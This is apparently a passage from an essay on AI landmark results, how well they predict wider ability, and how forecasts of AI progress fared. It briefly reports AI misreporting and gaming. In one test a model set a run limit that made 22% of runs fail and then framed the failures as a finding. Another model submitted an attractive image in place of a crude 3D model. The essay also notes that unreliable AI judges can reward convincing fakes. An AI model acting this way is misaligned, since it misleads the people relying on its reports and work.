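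A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems within the contestants' time limits. They read the questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean, so the AlphaZero approach was not necessary for a gold medal. The comparison doesn't show that the approach was worse, because the 2025 systems were newer and the problems were different. Google's system also did some searching, using what the company calls parallel thinking, which explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. Google did not explain in much detail how this works.

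AlphaEvolve combines a language model with search in another way. It has Google's Gemini write short programs that look for solutions, then repeatedly modifies the most successful programs. Mathematicians tried it on 67 problems, Quanta Magazine reports. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched the best for 36 and fell short on eight. This is an explicit search guided by learning, but it works best on problems where a program can score each solution.

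In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to work on a question from 1983 about whether a method for finding the minimum of a function always settles on an answer. ChatGPT supplied many of the steps, but it kept giving him incorrect proofs. Ryu did the checking that Lean does for AlphaProof, and put the parts that were right into his next prompt. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full proof a few days later.

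### What is known about the methods of 2026

The public knows less about how AI found the proofs of 2026 than about how AlphaGo or AlphaProof worked. OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, so it clearly used a lot of computation at test time. But the number doesn't show how the agents divided the work, how many approaches they abandoned or whether anything like a tree search directed them. The forum user gw even had to guess which model was responsible. Based on the labels on OpenAI's loss chart, gw guessed GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining.

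The Riemann proof is similar. Anyone with enough computing power can check the Lean version, but a finished proof looks much the same whether a program found it by searching in Lean or someone worked it out in ordinary language and then translated it. Alpöge's phrase "working with Claude" also leaves open how much of the thinking each did.

Anthropic's disclosure about its training computation also bears on Sutton's lesson. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each. Faisal notes that this is far less than outsiders had estimated, and that better algorithms have mattered more than bigger training runs. If so, a forecast based only on training computation would have missed much of Anthropic's recent progress.

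Sutton could fairly reply that he never dismissed algorithms. He claims that the best ones are general methods that make good use of computation, and reinforcement learning on long chains of thought is one. But then a landmark result may depend as much on somebody finding such a method as on the price of computation. The total computation also has to include test-time computation, which 10,000 agents use in large amounts.

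### Sutton against language models

Many people, including the economist Brad DeLong, took the success of language models as the best confirmation of Sutton's essay. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, DeLong (2025) wrote that the models had shown the lesson to be much truer than Sutton would have dared imagine, though he also asked where its limits were. Sutton himself disagreed, and in an interview published a day earlier by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models were the wrong starting point for general AI.

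Sutton's main complaint about language models was that they learn from people instead of from experience. Pretraining teaches a model what a person would say, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. He did not count predicting the next token as a real goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the outside world. He argued that without a goal, a system has no way to tell which of its actions are right. He also objected that language models do not keep learning while people use them.

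In 2025, Richard Sutton was unsure whether large language models were an example of the bitter lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computation but also depend on enormous amounts of human knowledge. He expected them to run short of human data eventually and lose to systems that gather their own. They would then be another case of built-in knowledge that helps at first and later holds researchers back. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which he wrote with David Silver earlier that year, gives AlphaProof as an example of a system that generates its own data. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with Lean, a formal proof system.

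Patel responded in a later essay that imitation and experience are compatible, because a model that has learned from human text can solve problems often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it. He pointed out that learning from human games did AlphaGo no harm, even though AlphaZero later did better without them. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because it inherits most of that ability through evolution, and he described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution.

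Marcus welcomed the interview as a sign that Sutton had come to share his doubts about language models. Both now agree that imitating text isn't enough, but Marcus wants to replace it with systems that have more built-in structure, while Sutton wants systems that have less built-in knowledge and learn more from experience.

Reasoning models weaken Sutton's complaint about goals, because their later training rewards them for reaching the right answer. He partly allowed for this in the interview, saying that mathematics is more like planning than like learning about the physical world, and that a system working on a proof can have a real goal. The proofs of 2026 therefore don't directly contradict him, but they do show that systems that started from human text could go beyond what people had already worked out, at least in a subject where a computer can check the result. Epoch AI cautions that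 the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

No experiment has yet shown which of the two positions is right, as AlphaGo Zero did for Go. R1-Zero learned to reason without human examples of reasoning, but it had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing. The equivalent of AlphaGo Zero would be a system that learned nearly everything from its own experience and then outperformed the language models. Sutton expects somebody to build one, but he hasn't said how much computation it would need.

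## Whether success in one domain predicts success in others

Very little outside games came of Deep Blue's success at chess. Part of its strength came from rules specific to chess. One rule raised the value of a rook when the pawn in front of it was "levered", meaning that the pawn could get out of the rook's way by capturing an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's developers, whom Nielsen cites, said this rule was crucial to its play in the second game against Kasparov, but the rule is useless for anything except chess. Deep Blue's search was more general, but it was much like the search in many programs of the 1960s, so other researchers found little in it to borrow.

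Nielsen thought AlphaGo mattered because of how it evaluated Go positions. Strong players rely on judgements such as "good shape", which nobody had managed to turn into a formula, so DeepMind trained a network to learn them. Other teams could try the same approach on any skill that experts can't put into words, provided they had or could generate enough examples. Nielsen called AlphaGo the leading edge of this development, not a revolutionary breakthrough in itself. He ended by wondering whether networks might soon capture some of the judgement that goes into writing proofs or stories. Four years later GPT-3 was writing passable stories, and nine years after AlphaGo language models were writing proofs good enough for an Olympiad gold medal.

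AlphaGo and language models both succeeded because neural networks improve with more data and computation. AlphaGo's success was therefore a sign that others would follow, even though it did not lead directly to language models. The transformer, the architecture behind those models, came out of research on translation and drew little on work on Go.

### Where AlphaGo's methods spread

DeepMind's later programs are a more direct test of whether the methods themselves were useful elsewhere. In December 2017, less than two years after the Lee match, AlphaZero used one training procedure to learn chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. MuZero added Atari games in 2019. By 2022 Google was using a version of MuZero to compress YouTube videos, reducing the data needed by about 4%.

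AlphaTensor, also from 2022, treated a mathematical problem as a game. The problem was to multiply two matrices (square grids of numbers) using as few multiplications as possible, and each move in the game added one multiplication. The usual method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaTensor found a way to do it with 47, though only for a kind of arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaProof followed in 2024.

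The method worked on new problems, but training a system on one problem did not make it skilled at the others. AlphaTensor, for example, can't play Go. The problems all resemble games in that a program can try millions of moves with little compute and get an exact score.

In other domains, developers mostly used other methods. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins with a network that learned from known structures, without self-play or tree search. Even on AlphaTensor's problem, the next advance came from AlphaEvolve, a system built on language models, which in 2025 found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

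### Gaps in superhuman play

AlphaGo's kind of skill can also fail within Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to beat KataGo, a free Go program that learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

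The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often does not predict a loss until one move before the capture. With 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any person, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

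People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from records of the adversary's games. Playing online without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way.

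By the usual formula, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo means an Elo lead of about 620 points. But the adversary otherwise plays badly and loses to most amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. No set of ratings can fit these results, because it would have to put the adversary above KataGo, amateurs above the adversary and KataGo above amateurs. Elo ratings work well among players who are trying to play good Go, but they can't predict results against an opponent whose only skill is exploiting one weakness.

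KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won again, in a slightly different way. In a follow-up study, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. One was to alternate between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. These are the attackers' win rates against each defence:

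| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Trained on more ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on more ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
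| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. The 91% came from a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more, but none stopped newly trained attackers.

Tseng and colleagues' other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Ring attacks also beat that program, so convolution can't be the cause of the weakness. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake.

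Beginners can easily learn to defend against the ring, so KataGo probably doesn't have the same concepts as a strong human player. Predictions of its performance elsewhere based on what a person of its strength could do are therefore likely to be wrong. But KataGo is still strong in ordinary play. Enthusiasts and professionals used it for about three years, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness. Nielsen had warned in 2016 that tiny changes to a picture could make an excellent image classifier fail, so this kind of fragility seems to be common to neural networks.

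### Scores on ARC-AGI

Scores on the two later versions of Chollet's ARC test, the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and the interactive environments of ARC-AGI-3, have risen very quickly:

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models | Under 1% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
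| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% standard |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

The o3 score comes from Chollet and colleagues' 2025 paper on ARC-AGI-2, and the Fable score comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Smaller teams made similar progress in a yearly competition whose winning programs anyone can run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

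"Standard" and "adapted" refer to the software that connects the model to the test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in the standard setup, while the adapted setup preserves its earlier reasoning from one step to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. The adapted setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest level of reasoning effort, and from 38.6% to 98.4% at medium effort. It also cost less to run.

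*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the score to the setup. The setup clearly mattered, but ARC Prize describes the adapter as supplying memory, not hints about the environments. People remember their recent thoughts without help, so the score with the adapter may be the fairer comparison with them. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

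ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of each environment in a compact symbolic shorthand and used it to plan. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found this extraordinarily vindicating because he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. If GPT-6 Astra learned to make such models, the result vindicates him only in part, since he had expected people to build in much of the machinery. He also thought the score did not prove general intelligence, and he predicted many problems on open-ended tasks in the real world. He made that prediction in early September, before Epoch AI published its tests of such tasks.

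### From one subject to another

AI's ability can vary a lot even within one subject. In an interview with Epoch AI, recorded before the proofs of late 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models were definitely better than he was at proving certain inequalities but not very good at algebraic geometry or number theory. In algebraic geometry, they mostly looked for a similar result in the literature and added a step or two. He thought the inequalities were easier partly because there was more training data and because writing code helps with them.

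Someone who had judged AI's ability at number theory by its skill with inequalities would have overestimated it at the time, but that estimate would soon have stopped being too high. Litt had thought that the main obstacle in mathematics, as elsewhere, was that models couldn't yet do work that takes a person six months. He said that once they could do such work in software engineering, he wouldn't be surprised to see them do high-quality mathematical research.

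Epoch AI also calculates separate versions of its index for mathematics and software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals roughly five months of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year. If the two scales are comparable, a model's ability in one subject is a decent guide to its ability in the other. But computers can check much of the work in both subjects.

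General-purpose models are also getting better at games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models struggled to beat the strategy video game Slay the Spire in the spring, but six months later were winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. These models learned to play the game well even though developers built them for much broader purposes, whereas AlphaZero's designers started with games and then looked for other uses.

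### Work without a clean score

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count it as a success if a reasonable client would find it at least as good. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported a score of 41.3%, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

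This is a very fast rise for work that has no simple score, and it counts against the view that AI improves only at closed tasks. Some of the rise came from better setups. For instance, the Center for AI Safety found that results improved when a second AI agent criticised each piece of work until the first agent had fixed it. At 41.3%, Fable 5.2 still failed on most projects.

The Center also tried to replace the human judges with an AI. After tuning the AI to match people's verdicts on older models, the Center had it judge two newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice. A developer who used an unreliable judge to reward a model in training would risk teaching it to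 produce convincing fakes, which may be one reason why AI has made slower progress on such work than on mathematics.

The Center found that AI's success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a person would need for a project increased. Models could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. METR's time horizons work for software because longer software tasks are generally harder for AI. That pattern doesn't hold for freelance work in general, so a forecaster couldn't reliably apply time horizons to it.

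Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, whereas an employee would have to meet all of them. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that called for judgement. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

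The next round, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a large difference in practical work that their roughly equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not reflect. ARC-AGI-3 did put Fable ahead in the standard setup, but one pair of models isn't enough to show which test better predicts practical work.

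Marcus's prediction has held up fairly well so far. However, these tests are demanding, and the work of one research organisation is a small sample. An output that meets 82% of the requirements can also save a person a lot of time, even if nobody would accept it unchanged.

### Which landmarks predicted wider ability

The time between a landmark result and success on other tasks has varied widely:

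| Landmark result | Success on other tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Very little with its methods | – |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | AlphaZero at chess and shogi | 21 months |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | AlphaTensor's faster matrix multiplication | Six and a half years |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | AlphaProof at the Mathematical Olympiad | Just over eight years |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | The Navier–Stokes proof | 14 months |
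| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | Epoch AI's tasks at employee standard | Not reached by late November 2026 |

How broad a task looks has been a poor guide to whether success at it will carry over to other domains. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions at *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show with questions on almost every subject. IBM then spent years trying to adapt it to cancer treatment, with disappointing results, and sold much of its health business in 2022. Watson combined many components that IBM had built for answering quiz questions. AlphaGo played only Go, but its method needed much less knowledge specific to its task, and DeepMind soon removed most of that knowledge.

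The landmark results that predicted success in other domains came from methods like this, and that success came first on problems where a computer could check the answer. The lag between a landmark result and success elsewhere also seems to have shortened. DeepMind had to turn each new problem into a game and train a new system for it, whereas anyone can try a language model on a new subject the day the model is released.

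The lag is longer for open-ended work, and nobody can yet say by how much. Sixteen months after the Olympiad gold medals, the best model could do about two fifths of the freelance projects. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls that model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still finds that it falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, test models in eleven valuable fields, from chip design to law, and the best model scores 12%. They built the test to be very hard, so this score is more useful for measuring future progress than for estimating how much of the work AI can do today.

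## How forecasts made before landmark results turned out

When a landmark result surprises experts, progress may have been unusually fast, or the experts may have forecast it badly. Forecasts for computer Go varied widely. Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in 2014 that a program might need another ten years to beat the best players. Early in 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in programs' strength and arrived at 2015. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

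Coulom's forecast was off by about eight years and Yamashita's by one, or by two if superhuman play began with the win over Ke Jie in 2017. Yamashita was a little lucky, because Go programs climbed the online rankings more slowly after 2011, and anyone who repeated his calculation in early 2015 would probably have got a later and less accurate date. Bowling was right, but he gave only a maximum, so we can't tell how much a win after 14 months would have surprised him.

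Alex Champandard, who works on AI for games, recalled a meeting about a year before the announcement at which experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another large company could speed up progress in Go. They could not have known that DeepMind was making one. Coulom understood Go programs as well as anyone, but his forecast also depended on how much a company would spend.

Early forecasts for chess were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. In 1968 the Scottish chess champion David Levy bet John McCarthy and others that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978, but admitted that his last opponent was far stronger than he had thought possible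 in 1968. Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, beat him 4–0 in 1989. By 1996 some experts, including McDermott, had become too pessimistic.

Linear extrapolation would have been more accurate than most of these guesses. The best chess programs were rated roughly 2,000 in the late 1970s, and Kasparov was rated about 2,800 in 1997. At the 50 points a year that Grace later measured, a program would close that gap in 16 years, in the mid-1990s. Nobody in 1978 could have been sure that the rate would hold. But Brundage notes that research on technology forecasting had already found that formal models usually beat intuition, so the failure of experts' intuitions about Go should not have surprised anyone.

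These examples can't show whether experts usually expect too little progress, because they all concern events that eventually happened. If we look only at such events, every probability below 100% seems too low. A fair test would use questions chosen in advance, including some about events that didn't happen.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned one of the first such tests in 2021. He had professional forecasters predict the best scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. They also expected more than 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high.

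Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on the last day of June 2022, three years earlier than forecasters had predicted. Steinhardt pointed out that the forecasting question closed that same day. If Google had published a day later, the forecasters would have looked far more accurate. Progress was slower than they had expected on another benchmark, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

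The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly from the top 2% of an earlier tournament on world politics sponsored by a US intelligence agency. The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025. By then, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

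Four of those questions were about AI benchmarks or the Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
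| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. Both groups had less excuse than the 2021 forecasters, because Minerva's result came out in the tournament's first month and they could have taken it into account.

Yet the same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate than the experts on climate technology but less accurate on AI. Across all 38 questions,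 the two groups were about equally accurate.

The errors about climate technology suggest that participants were not simply too cautious about technology in general. AI advanced quickly compared with the other things they were forecasting, but poor forecasting also contributed to their errors. Individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend, or one that assumed no change. These rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all participants' answers was considerably more accurate than individual answers, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

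The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether these scores could help decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. It can repeat the test when more of the questions resolve in 2030.

### The Olympiad wager

Christiano and Yudkowsky failed to agree on a bet about most of their differences, but they found one about the Mathematical Olympiad. In late 2021 they discussed whether an AI system would win gold by 2025. Christiano put the probability at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky at more than 16%. Christiano wrote up the terms a few months later and said that Yudkowsky would deserve one "bit" of credit if he won, meaning that the odds on Yudkowsky's view should double.

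The bettors had to settle many details to make the bet fair. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the same question, required developers to finish the software and choose its settings before they saw the problems. A company couldn't enter a hundred systems and report only the best, or give one system a hundred attempts of four and a half hours each. These rules matter because a weak system may produce one good result by luck if it gets enough attempts.

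Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this about twice the probability that Christiano had, which makes the result modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Someone who had thought their views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's 67%. Christiano had also given less than 4% to a system solving the hardest problem, chosen by a set rule, at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. This did not happen, and both companies' systems failed on the sixth problem in 2025.

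The bet was the kind of advance commitment that had been missing before AlphaGo. Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

How surprising the gold medals were depended on when people had last made a forecast. Christiano's 8% was close to the 8.6% that the tournament's experts gave in 2022. After AlphaProof's silver-medal performance in July 2024, gold was an obvious next step. One trader on Manifold at some point offered to buy at a price implying a 70% chance. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI asked in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* whether AI could win gold that year, and warned that its ability was already high. Specialists were by then half expecting the result, but a mathematician who had last considered the question in 2022 could reasonably have been shocked.

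### Forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely can do rather well over a single year. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the year's progress, and 421 took part. They were not typical of AI researchers. Most had some experience in the field, but usually five years or less, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

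| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Those for Cybench and OSWorld were too low, but still allowed for very large gains. The SWE-Bench forecast was close to the actual score but overestimated the gain, since forecasters expected about 16 percentage points and models achieved nine. Some forecasters had seen only an older, lower starting score, which makes their overestimate a bit more surprising.

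Epoch AI suggests two causes for the error on Cybench, based on the reasons a few dozen forecasters gave. Some forecasters said the benchmark was hard but did not extend the trend in its scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might draw attention to their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The same forecasters were much worse at predicting AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenues of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual total was $30.4 billion. They had started from an outdated figure, but even with the correct one, the tripling that the bolder forecasters expected would have given only about $19 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

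People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores for 2025 than everyone else did, but their forecasts for that year were about as accurate overall. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that benchmarks measure the abilities that matter most.

These forecasters had an advantage over Coulom. A benchmark has past scores and somebody is certain to publish new ones, so a decent forecast for the next year mostly requires extending the trend. Forecasters can't do this for a famous unsolved problem because it has no partial scores.

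### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks the same people both kinds of question. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025 and surveys its members roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts who answered at least one of the first three surveys. They include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

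The institute chose whom to invite mainly by citations, highly rated conference papers, employers and influence on policy. Most of them did not join. Those who did were twice as likely as those invited to have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI, and less than half as likely to work at a leading AI company. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the results hardly changed.

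For each question, members see background information, any past figures, and the rule that will decide the answer. When the answer is a number, they give a median and the values they think it has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The institute pays prizes for accuracy, using a scoring method that gives members the best expected score when they report what they believe.

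One of the first questions had a serious flaw. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that each one best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues originally reported this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest match.

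But a share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is certain that 25% of the panel will choose slow progress, 52% moderate and 23% rapid should answer 23% for rapid progress, while believing there is no chance that most of the panel will choose it. If another expert thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose rapid progress and a 77% chance that nobody will, they should also answer 23%, because that is the average of those outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute changed its wording after readers pointed this out.

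The scenarios were also a poor measure of expectations of slow progress. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and AI that could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Members who expected less had to choose it because the institute offered no slower option. The panel's forecasts about mathematics don't have these problems, since the institute asked members directly for the probability of an event.

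### Twenty per cent by 2030

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answers of the 277 who replied were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came in September 2026, about a year after the survey.

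The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least 50% for 2030, and a quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 81%. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%, almost the same as the experts' 20.4%.

Experts who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. The problem later turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Some also pointed to the Olympiad medals and to how easy proofs are to check. Experts who gave low probabilities tended to reply that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career and may require entirely new concepts. One quoted the president of the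 Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

Hassabis's date was about two months too early, which is very close for a forecast of this kind. But he was talking about his own company's project, and a different company found the proof. OpenAI didn't begin its attempt until 1 September 2026, after it heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the problems. OpenAI reports that its agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. Its researchers had also given the agents some easier problems, and were surprised when about a hundred agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity. The researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes only after that result. An outsider in 2025 could have forecast that models would keep improving at mathematics,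 but could hardly have forecast this sequence of events.

Many experts with low forecasts relied on the historical record. Before 2025, people had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, which suggests about a 4% chance of a solution each year. At that rate, the chance of anybody solving at least one more in the five years to 2030 is about 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18%. The median expert gave AI roughly the same chance of contributing to a solution. That seems low for people who expected AI to become much better at mathematics, but the question's rules may partly explain it.

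The outcome of the forecast depends on a credible report from the Clay Institute that somebody has solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If people solved it with AI's help, most of a group of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the result as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models, so this test could matter, though the proof should pass it easily.

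Time is the bigger obstacle, because the Clay Institute awards a prize only when at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the proof. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed the superforecaster Dan Mayland, who read these rules first. Mayland gave 2% for 2027, because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, largely because of Hassabis's statement. He suspected that others gave lower forecasts for 2030 because they had missed the statement or were worried about the rules.

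If the institute applies the question as Mayland did, the Navier–Stokes proof can't count before September 2028. The official answer for 2027 would be no, even though AI produced a proof 15 months before the deadline. The prize for the only earlier solution, Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after the proof, and a similar delay would push the Navier–Stokes prize past 2030 as well. Some of the panel's caution was therefore about how long committees take rather than about AI, and we can't tell how much.

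### Can one event show that a forecast was bad?

The Brier score is a common way to score a probability, and Murphy and colleagues use it for the panel. It is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

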